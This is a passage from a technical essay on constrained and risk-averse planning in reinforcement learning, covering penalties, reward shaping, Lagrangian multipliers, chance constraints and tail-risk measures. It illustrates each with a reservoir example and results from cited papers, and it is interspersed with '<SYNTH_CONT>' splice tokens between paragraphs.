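This rule ranks runs, but a planner chooses between plans, each of which can lead to many different runs. Suppose a run earns between 0 and 100 points and a violation subtracts 200. Any run with a violation scores below any run without one. A plan that earns 60 points 99 per cent of the time and violates the limit the other 1 per cent still averages at least 57.4 points. A risk-neutral planner prefers it to a plan that always earns 50 points without a violation.

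*RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) also warns that the best policy under a penalty may still violate the constraint. It proves the weaker result that, if the penalty is large enough and a policy without violations exists, each action of the best policy has another nearby that satisfies the constraint and still makes progress. A separate controller has to find that nearby action.

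Large penalties also make the best plan harder to find. At a level of 49.6 units, 72 per cent of 50-day samples contain no overflow. Each overflow costs 1,000 points on average, while the true average cost over 50 days is 323. Estimates from these samples are therefore either zero or far too high. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on learning under constraints, notes that large weights can make gradients noisier and policies too cautious. It adds that a quadratic penalty typically enforces a constraint exactly only as its weight goes to infinity, whereas some penalties with a kink at the limit, such as the linear one, can do so at a finite weight.

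The point at which a penalty becomes too large depends on the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) varied the weight of a penalty for actions that a safeguard had to correct. Every weight tested worked on two tasks, and a simulated quadrotor needed a high one. On a navigation task with an obstacle on the direct route, the agent learned best with a low weight.

In extreme cases, a learner may stop acting altogether. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that an agent failed less often under tighter limits on total cost, but also became more cautious. At the tightest limit it stayed where it was and learned nothing about its task. The paper attributes this to heavy penalties early in training. The emptied reservoir is different because extreme caution is the best plan there under a penalty of 22,000 points, so a better search would not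 improve the plan, though it would help the agent.

Some designers replace the penalty with a chance of losing all future reward. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) adopts a version in which this chance grows with the severity of the violation relative to recent ones. When the agent violates several constraints at once, only the largest chance applies, so a designer can add a constraint without retuning the others.

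This would encourage violations in the reservoir, where no reward is positive and even losing the dam improved the return. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) identifies the same problem in robots penalised for using power, because a violation also shrinks that penalty. It addresses this by making every term of the reward non-negative, for example by rewarding low power use instead of penalising high use.

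### Rewards that guide without changing the goal

Designers also add rewards for another purpose, to help a planner find a good policy sooner. A violation penalty should change which policy is best. *Potential-based reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced, should leave the best policy as it was. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the term

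F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. Over a run these terms cancel except at the ends. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the result for a run that starts in s₀ and reaches s_T after T steps:

new return = old return + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting state does not depend on the policy. If the last potential does not depend on it either, every policy's return changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

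Suppose a designer wants to warn the planner when the reservoir rises above 80 units. There is no discounting, and the potential is minus the number of units above 80. If the level goes from 70 to 95, then to 85 and to 60, the shaping terms are −15, +10 and +5, which add up to zero. The planner loses points when the level rises, which gives it an early signal, and regains them when the level falls. An actual penalty of 1 point for each unit above 80 would subtract 20 points over the same days and give the planner a reason to hold less water.

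The cancellation fails if the run ends at 95 units, because the planner never gets its 15 points back. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the standard remedy, which is to set the potential of every final state to zero. Bonuses without a matching deduction are riskier. If the designer gave 5 points each time the level fell back below 80 and deducted nothing when it rose, the planner could collect points by repeatedly raising the level above 80 and letting it fall. Ng and colleagues prove that potential-based terms are the only additions of this kind that are safe in every environment, apart from rescaling the reward.

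Shaping does not make a planner risk-averse either. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that if all starting states have the same potential, shaping shifts the return of every run by the same constant. This leaves unchanged the variance of the return and any ranking of policies by their worst outcomes. In theory, a designer can therefore add shaping to a risk-averse planner without changing how it ranks policies. But Bahrpeyma reports that, in practice, adding a constant to the potential has measurably changed how well neural networks learn, although it should not affect the best policy.

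### Whether a penalty can replace risk aversion

Suppose each of two days may bring a loss of 10 points. Under the first plan, exactly one day brings a loss, and it is equally likely to be either day. Under the second, a coin toss decides whether both days bring a loss or neither does. An owner who wants to minimise the expected square of the total loss prefers the first plan, because that value is 100 under the first and 200 under the second.

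No penalty on each day's loss can express this preference. Each day has a 50 per cent chance of a loss under both plans, so both have the same average penalty, whatever the penalty's shape or size and even if it differs between days. The owner cares whether the losses come together, which does not affect the average of daily penalties.

But if the state on the second day records what happened on the first, the designer can deduct 100 points for a first loss and 300 for a second. The plans' average penalties are then 100 and 200 points, which match the owner's ratings.

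The result of Skalse and Abate on exponential, logarithmic and quadratic utilities follows from a general theorem. If two reward functions put all runs in the same order from worst to best, and G₁ and G₂ are the returns they give, then

G₁ = b × G₂ + a, with b above zero

If two returns rank runs in the same order, they can differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. A risk-averse utility ranks runs in the same order as the return but is a curved function of it, so it cannot be the return of any reward on states and actions.

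The theorem covers infinite runs. It assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which lets a run mix the rewards of two state-action pairs in any proportion by switching between them, much as binary digits can form any fraction. Skalse and Abate do not know whether this assumption is necessary. It excludes little in practice, since designers usually choose 0.9 or more.

The requirement that the order hold for every sequence of states and actions, even impossible ones, is more open to objection. A real reservoir cannot go from empty to full without inflow, so there seems little reason for its reward to rank such a run. Skalse and Abate accept that the result can fail when only possible runs count. If the system never returns to an earlier state and each run finishes in its own final state, as in the two-day example with a recorded loss, a reward can reproduce any function of the return. They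 reply that the designer would need to know the system in detail, and that the reward would not produce the same behaviour in another environment. This reply is strong for a robot that has to learn in unfamiliar surroundings, but weaker for a planner with a model of one dam.

Keeping the whole history in the state is rarely practical, but a running total may be enough. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Jiang and colleagues that adds the remaining safety budget to the state. When a run uses up its budget, the planner receives a single-step penalty proportional to all the cost so far. Jiang and colleagues say this allows limits on expected cost and on CVaR. The drawback is that the reward jumps suddenly where the budget runs out, and a neural network then has to approximate that jump.

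### Penalties or explicit constraints

An owner could instead state the limit directly and let the planner minimise shortages within it. Suppose the owner ranks every plan that meets a threshold above every plan that misses it, and ranks the plans that meet it by a second reward. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward on states and actions can rank all plans this way, except in trivial cases such as a threshold that every plan meets. A penalty may still give the same best plan as the limit, as a penalty of 45.4 points a unit does for a 1 per cent limit on overflow.

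Ramirez and colleagues show that sometimes no weight gives the right solution. In their example, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the x at which sin x equals ε. The penalised version minimises cos x + c × sin x instead. Any weight c below 1 leads to x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 leads to x = 0, which is far more cautious than necessary. This problem does not arise for the reservoir, because each further cut in overflow probability adds more shortage than the last, so every achievable target has its own weight.

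Another experiment used a classifier that had to assign an average probability of at least 70 per cent to one class. None of 20 fixed penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, brought that average within a percentage point of the target. A method that adjusts the weight during training (a Lagrange multiplier) came that close with 15 of 20 step sizes. At the target, its accuracy was 84 per cent, against 74 per cent for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. The paper notes that a finer grid might have found a good fixed weight.

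They also argue that limits make owners more accountable, because anyone can see when an owner relaxes a limit from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, while lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning. Still, they recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold, and they exempt from their criticism classical methods that penalise only the excess over a limit.

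The results of Chen and colleagues support both strict limits and penalties, depending on how heavily comfort is weighted. The competition's score weighted comfort at about four times its shadow price, so the strict version did as well as the best penalty and needed no tuning. When the researchers rescored the same runs with a weight far below the shadow price, meeting the limit strictly was no longer worthwhile, and a penalty beat the strict version by up to 28 per cent.

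The competition's own penalty was also the hardest version for neural networks to learn from by trial and error. Networks trained with it never learned to keep rooms comfortable, even though its weight was high enough in principle. Chen and colleagues suspect that one reward shared by all rooms hid the effect of each room's violation. Networks with an adjustable weight eventually scored best. Networks whose actions were corrected by a model before use kept rooms comfortable from the start, but their energy and carbon costs rose late in training, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Only two runs of each version lasted that long.

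Constraints do not always work best. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe-learning methods on simulated robots, including one that simply subtracts costs from rewards, and none did best on every task. The strongest result for a hard limit comes from *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026). Its controller allows only actions from which a backup policy can still reach safety. It had no violations in lane-keeping and quadrotor tests and outperformed every alternative tested.

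That guarantee assumes that the system has no random disturbances and that the designer knows it exactly. No release from the reservoir can guarantee a level below 100 the next morning, so the owner can only limit how often the level exceeds 100, or by how much on average.

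## Limits on expected cost and on the probability of violation

The owner of the reservoir can cap either the average overflow or its probability. For an average, the standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It has the same states, actions and transitions as an ordinary one but keeps two separate scores. The reward measures how well the system does its job, and a *safety cost*, which is never negative, measures how badly it breaks the limit. With J_R for the expected return of a policy π and J_C for its expected total safety cost over a run, the planner has to

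maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the *budget*. In the reservoir, the reward is minus the shortage and the safety cost is the number of units above 100. Suppose the owner accepts an average of 10 units of overflow in a season of 100 days. Since an overflow averages 10 units, that allows one overflow per season, or 1 per cent a day, and the planner holds 53.9 units.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

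Most planners solve this problem through the *Lagrangian*

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

where the *multiplier* λ is zero or more. For a fixed λ, the term λ × d is a constant, so a planner that maximises L is simply a risk-neutral planner with a penalty of λ for each unit of safety cost. The method alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current λ, then measures the policy's cost and updates the multiplier:

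new λ = max(0, λ + η × (J_C − d))

Here η is a step size. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) gives this as the standard form of the update. The penalty rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under budget, which is why *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

The table follows the reservoir with η = 1, starting without a penalty and letting the planner find its best level in every round.

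| Round | Multiplier | Level held | Expected overflow per season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.0 | 18.3 units |
| 1 | 8.3 | 58.6 | 15.9 units |
| 2 | 14.2 | 57.7 | 14.5 units |
| 10 | 34.8 | 55.1 | 11.2 units |
| Limit | 45.4 | 53.9 | 10 units |

The final multiplier, 45.4 points a unit, is the penalty that an owner would otherwise have to find by trial. With η = 30, the multiplier never settles at this value but keeps cycling through 0, 249, 48, 40, 57, 26 and 98, while the level swings between 60 and 43 units.

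Planners that learn by trial and error have a further difficulty because they change their policy only a little in each round. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the oscillation to the multiplier adjusting more slowly than the policy's safety behaviour changes. Fully optimising the multiplier in each round would not help. Yu, Song and colleagues point out in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the best multiplier for a fixed policy is zero if the cost is below the budget and the largest permitted value if it is above. They add a quadratic term and give extra weight to high-scoring runs, so that the multiplier changes smoothly and can rise before the mean cost reaches the budget.

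An older remedy is based on control engineering. The ordinary Lagrangian update adds up past violations. The method in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) also responds to the current violation and its rate of change. The paper reported less oscillation and the best results at the time on a standard set of safety tasks. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between this method and an ordinary Lagrangian one, even after considerable tuning.

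If the Lagrange multiplier fails, a system can far exceed its violation budget. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a Lagrangian learner with a 1 per cent budget ended with violation rates of 43 per cent on a pendulum and 59 per cent on a quadrotor. The pendulum results also varied greatly between training runs. The budget is a target for learning, so the finished policy still needs to be tested against it.

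Randomised policies remove part of the problem in the example of Ramirez and colleagues, where no fixed weight, and so no choice of multiplier, gave the right solution. If one policy has an expected cost of 0 and another has an expected cost of 20, choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected cost of 10 and the average of their returns. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) use this property in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* to prove that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same optimal value. The proof requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that stays strictly within every cost limit.

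Equal values do not guarantee that the planner finds the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. If both regions carry the same weight as the base, every policy scores the same, so the score does not identify the right one. Under any other weights, the top-scoring policies break at least one requirement. The paper's solution is to keep adjusting the multipliers while the system runs, so that the agent goes to a region it has neglected. This is unnecessary for the reservoir, because each multiplier leads to a single level.

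### Safe on average

The coin toss meets a budget of 10 even though half its runs cost 20. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a more extreme policy, which costs 0 in 90 of 100 runs and 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, so it satisfies a budget of 25, yet one run in ten costs four times the budget. The multiplier update uses only J_C − d, so it is the same for this policy as for one that costs 10 every time.

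The same happens in the reservoir, which is not a contrived example. At 53.9 units, overflow averages 10 units per season, as the owner asked, but more than a third of seasons have none and the worst 10 per cent average about 43 units.

Tetteh and Fleming measured how large the gap becomes in practice by training five standard methods on three simulated navigation tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used set of benchmarks. A small robot drives to targets or presses buttons among hazards. Each run lasts up to 1,000 steps, and each safety violation adds to its cost. The cost budget was 25. They ran each trained policy 100 times and averaged the costs of the ten highest-cost runs. The table gives one result for each method.

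| Method | Task | Return | Mean cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |

Across the nine combinations of method and task tested, the worst 10 per cent of runs cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Setting the budget on the mean only partly explains these overruns, since eight of the nine combinations also exceeded the budget on average. The exception was CPO, a method that limits how far the policy can move in each update, on one task. Its mean cost was 19, but its worst runs averaged 139, and it earned about a ninth of the return of the best methods on that task. On a further task, in which the robot pushes an object, SAC-Lagrangian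 achieved nothing, and its worst runs averaged a cost of 76 even though its overall mean was only 8.

A method can lower the average cost while the worst runs become more costly. In a car-navigation test in *Saute RL*, the method of Stooke and colleagues had a mean cost during training of 13.7, compared with 19.9 for an unconstrained learner, but its 99 per cent quantile was 83, compared with 68. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares average cost with the share of states in which all of a policy's possible actions stay within safety margins despite sensor errors. The method with the lowest average cost scored 97.4 per cent on this second measure, below the unconstrained learner's 98.4 per cent. The paper's own method, which constrains the worst runs, scored 99.1 per cent but had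 a higher average cost.

### Stricter constraints in navigation and locomotion

An obvious response is to tighten the constraint. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter methods in navigation among dense hazards:

- a gate that lets the policy pursue reward only where it can probably stay safe, and makes it reduce risk everywhere else;
- a state that includes the unspent part of the budget, with a penalty instead of the reward once the budget runs out;
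- a multiplier that responds to the costliest recent runs instead of the mean;
- a network that predicts the distribution of future costs for each action, so that the planner can penalise actions with a bad upper tail.

None of them worked. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, while the worst 10 per cent of runs on the main task still had a cost above about 130. The study covers 38 training runs, each with its own settings and a single random seed, so better settings may exist. *Saute RL*, which introduced the version with the unspent budget, reports a 99 per cent quantile of zero on its car task while losing only about 5 per cent of the return, so the approach can evidently succeed in some navigation tasks.

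Results were much better in locomotion tasks, where simulated robots run or hop and each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost. A method that combines a penalty on predicted tail costs with optimistic exploration kept the average cost of the worst episodes within the budget in every training run on three robots, and in four out of five on the fourth. Tetteh and Fleming removed each component in turn on two of the robots and found that neither was essential there. An ordinary SAC-Lagrangian learner also met the budget of 25 on both when they trained it with a stricter budget of 10 or 5, though on the simulated cheetah it earned 1,693 points, compared with 2,868 for the combined method.

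The successful method also used a fixed multiplier for each task, which amounts to an ordinary penalty with a hand-picked weight. When the multiplier was adjusted automatically on one robot, the final policy met the limit but had a negative return.

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. A running robot can slow down and still cover ground. They suspect that in navigation the hazards lie where the robot has to go. On the button-pressing task, only 7 per cent of runs were safe and earned a high return.

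Part of this explanation is true by definition. If the worst 10 per cent of runs have an average cost of no more than 25, at least 90 per cent of all runs must have a cost of 25 or less. The rest is inferred from eight tasks. Every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so another difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible. Frequent safe runs with high returns are also not enough to meet the limit. With a single hazard on the course, 90 per cent of runs were safe and earned the full return, but the worst 10 per cent still had an average cost of 40.9.

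### Safety margins

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of violation directly. For one day in the reservoir, with upper limit u, level x and random inflow W, it requires

P(x + W > u) ≤ ε

where ε is the probability the owner will accept. The planner must therefore leave room for the inflow's quantile at 1 − ε. That room, u − x, is the *safety margin*. For exponential inflow with mean m, the condition e^(−(u−x)/m) ≤ ε gives

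x ≤ u − m × ln(1/ε)

If inflow were normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it would give

x ≤ u − μ − z × σ

where z is the quantile of the standard normal distribution at 1 − ε, or 3.09 for a limit of 0.1 per cent. This conversion is exact, as *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) shows for any linear limit with normally distributed disturbances. The planner no longer has to deal with probabilities, only with a stricter limit on the predicted average level.

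At a limit of 0.1 per cent a day, the exponential formula gives a margin of 69.1 units and a level of 30.9. A risk-neutral planner chooses the same level when the overflow penalty is about 945 times the shortage penalty. An owner who sets this limit is in effect treating one unit of overflow as at least as bad as 945 units of shortage, a ratio few people would choose if asked for it directly. The owner will also be short of water by almost 20 units on an average day.

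The planner can still meet the limit when conditions change, provided its model includes the change. If mean inflow rises to 12 units and the planner uses the new mean, it lowers the level from 30.9 to 17.1, and overflow stays at 0.1 per cent of days. If it still uses the old mean, it keeps the level at 30.9, and overflow occurs on 0.32 per cent of days, about three times the limit.

The shape of the distribution matters even more. If inflow were normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, both 10 units, the permitted level would be 59.1. At that level, the actual exponential inflow causes an overflow on 1.7 per cent of days, 17 times what the owner allowed. *A characteristic function framework for chance constraint programming in stochastic model predictive control* (Ying, Löfberg and Hansson, 2026) avoids the normal approximation by computing the probability numerically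 for whatever distribution the user specifies.

Margins also grow with the length of a fixed plan, because the variance of the level adds up from day to day. *Chance-constrained Stochastic MPC of Astlingen Urban Drainage Benchmark Network* (2020) models storage tanks in a city's drains in the same way. Under a normal approximation, a nine-day plan for the reservoir needs a margin of 93 units above the expected level to keep the probability of violation to 0.1 per cent. Leaving that margin would mean keeping the reservoir nearly empty. A policy needs a margin for only one day.

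### From one day to a season

A limit of 0.1 per cent a day still allows a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one overflow in 100 days. An owner who wants to limit the risk over a whole season needs a *joint* chance constraint, which limits the probability of any violation during that period. *Chance-constrained optimal inflow control in hyperbolic supply systems with uncertain demand* (2020) sets out both kinds of limit for a supplier who must meet demand, one applying to each moment separately and the other to an entire interval.

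The traditional shortcut uses Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their probabilities. To keep the risk for a season below 5 per cent, the owner can allow 0.05 per cent on each of the 100 days, which means holding 24.0 units. The exact figure for independent days is 24.2, so the shortcut wastes almost nothing. It wastes more when violations occur together. If the same storm filled five identical reservoirs, either all of them would overflow or none would, so dividing the risk by five would add 16 units of unused room to each. In *Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, Cohn, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead impose one joint limit on all the reservoirs along a river and model how their inflows are related.

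Some limits are impossible to meet. Even if the planner empties the reservoir every day, the chance of an overflow within 100 days is 0.45 per cent, so no policy satisfies a limit of 0.1 per cent for the season. Over an infinite horizon, an overflow is certain. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, show that a joint limit over an infinite horizon can be met with unbounded disturbances, but only if the probability of a first violation falls quickly enough over time. The reservoir does not meet this condition because rainfall is equally unpredictable every day.

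They also show how to express a joint limit in a constrained Markov decision process. They add a marker to the state that records whether the system has ever left the safe range, and assign a cost of 1 to the first violation and 0 to later ones. The expected total cost then equals the probability of any violation, so the chance constraint becomes a limit of ε on that cost. The multiplier becomes a fixed penalty for the first violation.

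After the first overflow of the season, this constraint gives the planner no reason to prevent another, so the planner returns to 60 units or more to avoid shortages. The planner may also choose to fail when that lowers the expected cost. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doing nothing has no cost but is unsafe, while trying has a cost of 1 point and succeeds half the time. If the owner requires a 25 per cent probability of safety, the policy with the lowest expected cost tries only half the time, although trying every time would double that probability.

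In a simulation by Schmid and colleagues, a delivery robot had to reach its target safely with a probability of 60 per cent. Under the usual objective, which counts the cost of every run, the robot sometimes gave up to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. Schmid and colleagues instead count only the cost of safe runs, which removes the incentive to fail in order to save energy. The average cost of a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7. They consider the usual objective reasonable where violations are mild and reversible, as when an office is a few degrees too warm, but meaningless for an airline, because the fuel a plane doesn't burn after crashing is not a saving.

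### Bounds from the mean and variance

A planner that knows only the mean and variance of a cost can still guarantee a probability limit. Cantelli's inequality states that, for a cost C with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any k above zero,

P(C ≥ μ + k) ≤ σ² / (σ² + k²)

Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with a finite variance, and no bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter. To limit the probability of violation to ε using this bound, the mean must lie σ × √(1/ε − 1) below the limit. At 2 per cent, this is 7 standard deviations, compared with about 2 for a normal distribution. The table applies all three calculations to one day's inflow.

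| Limit on overflow per day | Highest level, normal formula | Highest level, exponential formula | Highest level, Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73.6 | 70.0 | 46.4 |
| 2% | 69.5 | 60.9 | 20.0 |
| 1% | 66.7 | 53.9 | none |
| 0.1% | 59.1 | 30.9 | none |

At a limit of 2 per cent, the level from Cantelli's inequality leads to an overflow on only 0.03 per cent of days. At 1 per cent, even an empty reservoir fails the Cantelli test, although 53.9 units would meet the limit. *MASTO* (2026), a method for planning spacecraft trajectories, replaces a related bound from its authors' earlier work with a normal approximation because the bound was also too conservative.

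Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, take the opposite view. Their method, Canary, limits the probability that the total cost C of a run exceeds a number ℓ by requiring

(1/ε − 1) × σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)² and μ ≤ ℓ

A planner can meet this condition by lowering the mean cost or by making the cost vary less between runs. The mean and variance are estimated from every run that has any cost, so the estimates stay usable at strict limits, where a planner that counts violations may have hardly any to count.

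Canary was tested on three simulated tasks, with a 2 per cent limit on the violation rate and 30 training runs each. Its violation rate settled at 0.2 per cent for a walking robot with a limited battery, 1.1 per cent for navigation among hazards and 1.6 per cent for crossing a frozen lake. Every run met the limit on the first task, and 87 per cent did on each of the others. Meeting the limit greatly reduced the walking robot's return, which was 81 with Canary and 203 with a method that counted violations. That method exceeded the limit, with a violation rate of 3.0 per cent. For navigation, a method that constrains the average of the worst runs was just as reliable as Canary and had a slightly higher return, though the difference may be due to chance.

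The same experiments are evidence against the normal approximation. For the walking robot, a normal distribution with the measured mean and variance would have underestimated the probability of violation by a factor of about two million. If the designer knows the distribution, as in the reservoir example, computing the quantile is better than using either the normal approximation or Cantelli's inequality. If only the mean and variance are reliable, Cantelli's inequality at least errs towards overestimating the probability of violation.

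None of these probability limits accounts for the size of a violation. A limit of 0.1 per cent rules out a plan that overflows by 1 unit on 0.2 per cent of days but allows one that overflows by 80 units on 0.1 per cent of days, although the second spills 40 times as much water on average. This hardly matters for the single reservoir, but with linked reservoirs a limit on the number of overflows favours putting the whole surplus into one of them, as a jump penalty does. *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (2026) mentions CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, as an alternative that accounts for size.

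## Reducing the variance of the return

Unlike a probability limit, the variance of the return takes account of size, because it squares each run's distance from the average. A run that ends 1,000 points below the average counts a hundred times as much as one that ends 100 points below. The *mean-variance objective* subtracts a multiple of this variance from the expected return:

E[Z] − (θ/2) × Var[Z]

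The number θ sets the degree of risk aversion, and at θ = 0 the planner is risk-neutral. Harry Markowitz proposed the same trade-off for investment portfolios in 1952. A closely related objective, the *entropic utility*, is

U(Z) = −(1/θ) × log E[exp(−θ × Z)]

The entropic utility turns each return into an exponential that grows quickly as the return falls, averages these exponentials and converts the result back into points. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the owner loses 20 points or nothing. With θ = 0.1, the average exponential is (e² + 1)/2, or 4.19, and the entropic utility is −14.3. An owner with this utility would accept a sure loss of up to 14.3 points to avoid a gamble that loses 10 on average. The mean-variance score of the same gamble is −10 − 0.05 × 100, or −15.

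The two scores are close because the first is an approximation of the second. For small θ, the exponential series gives

E[exp(−θZ)] = 1 − θE[Z] + (θ²/2)E[Z²] − …

Since log(1 + y) = y − y²/2 + …, taking the logarithm gives

log E[exp(−θZ)] = −θE[Z] + (θ²/2)(E[Z²] − E[Z]²) − …

The bracket is the variance. Multiplying by −1/θ then gives

U(Z) = E[Z] − (θ/2) × Var[Z] + terms in θ² and higher powers

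If the return is normally distributed, the higher terms are zero and the two objectives are identical. Otherwise, the next term is θ²/6 times the third central moment, the average cubed distance from the mean. Rare large losses make this moment negative, so the mean-variance objective tends to overrate plans with a small risk of a large loss. *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (Smith and Chapman, 2021) adds that when the approximation does not hold, the exponential objective combines infinitely many moments, which makes θ hard to interpret.

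### Lower variance in the reservoir

Every reward in the reservoir is zero or a penalty, so all the variance in the return comes from the penalties. At the risk-neutral level of 58.3 units, with penalties of 10 points per unit of overflow and 1 point per unit of shortage, overflows account for over 99 per cent of the variance. Lowering the water level reduces both the variance and the risk of overflow. The table gives the best level for a planner that holds the same level every day.

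| θ | Level, mean-variance | Overflow probability per day | Level, entropic utility | Overflow probability per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.3 | 1.55% | 58.3 | 1.55% |
| 0.005 | 57.6 | 1.44% | 56.9 | 1.34% |
| 0.009 | 57.0 | 1.36% | 49.9 | 0.67% |
| 0.0099 | 56.9 | 1.34% | 32.2 | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 50.1 | 0.68% | none | none |

As θ rises, the level the entropic planner holds changes little at first, then falls by almost 18 units between θ = 0.009 and θ = 0.0099. From θ = 0.01 its utility is minus infinity at every level, for the same reason that a steep exponential penalty has an infinite average. The mean-variance planner's level hardly changes over this range. At θ = 0.009, holding 58.3 units scores −3.1 points a day on the mean-variance objective and −14.6 on the entropic utility. Nearly all of the difference comes from the higher-order terms that the mean-variance approximation omits.

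The mean-variance planner never holds less than about 34 units, however large θ is, because the variance of the return is lowest there. At that level the reservoir still overflows on 0.14 per cent of days. Emptying it would make overflows about 30 times rarer but would raise the variance by a sixth. An almost empty reservoir is short of water nearly every day, and each extra unit of inflow then changes the penalty by a point, so the return varies with the weather.

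Writing L for the loss, this follows from

Var[L] = E[L²] − E[L]²

When losses are rare, the average loss is much smaller than a typical loss, so its square contributes little to the variance. The variance then works like a quadratic penalty on the loss, and reducing it makes the system safer. When losses are routine, a planner can also reduce the variance by making them more regular. In the heated rooms, rewards also depend on heating and on distance from the target, so some of the variance comes from fluctuations that never bring a room near its lower limit.

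### A better plan with a lower score

Variance also counts good surprises as risk. Suppose one plan always pays 0, while another pays 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. The second is never worse and sometimes better. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 0.1 × 10² − 1² = 9, so the score "mean minus 0.2 × variance" is

1 − 0.2 × 9 = −0.8

The plan that always pays 0 scores 0, so the planner chooses it and turns down a free chance of 10 points.

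*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) proposes six axioms for measures of risk in robotics. Measuring risk by variance violates one of them, *monotonicity*. Under this axiom, if one car has lower costs than another in all weather, the measure should rate it as less risky.

The problem remains when the planner receives only penalties. If we subtract 10 points from every outcome in the example, the planner must choose between a guaranteed loss of 10, such as the penalty for a flood, and a plan that avoids the loss one time in ten. It scores the guaranteed loss at −10 and the plan at −10.8, so it would choose the guaranteed flood.

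The slope of the objective shows when this can happen. If a possible return z has probability p, raising z slightly changes the mean-variance score at the rate

p × (1 − θ × (z − E[Z]))

Improving an outcome therefore lowers the score once that outcome is more than 1/θ above the average. In the example, θ is 0.4, so the threshold is 2.5 points above the average, and the payment of 10 is 9 points above the average. In the reservoir at 58.3 units, a 100-day season without any penalty is 168 points better than average, so a mean-variance planner with θ above about 0.006 would improve its score by giving away points in such a season.

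This mistake cannot occur with the entropic utility, because a higher return always lowers the exponential term and so raises the utility. With θ = 0.4, the free chance of 10 points has a utility of +0.26. Patton and colleagues list monotonicity among the advantages of the entropic utility, but the planner in their 2021 paper optimises the mean-variance approximation, which is not monotonic.

Another option is to penalise only returns below the mean. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, a survey of risk-averse control, mention the *upper semideviation*, the average amount by which a cost exceeds its mean, with the excess counted as zero for costs below the mean. For returns, the equivalent is the average shortfall below the mean. In the example this shortfall is 0.9, so the plan's score, the mean minus 0.2 × shortfall, is 0.82 and the planner accepts it.

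### Planning one step at a time

*Dynamic programming* finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step. For each state it computes the best value that the planner can still achieve, then uses these values to choose the action one step earlier. For a risk-neutral planner the rule is

V_t(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + E[V_{t+1}(s′)] }

The entropic utility allows the same procedure because the exponential of a sum is a product. Rewards already received multiply every future possibility by the same factor, so they cannot change which action is best. The rule becomes

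V_t(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (1/θ) × log E[exp(−θ × V_{t+1}(s′))] }

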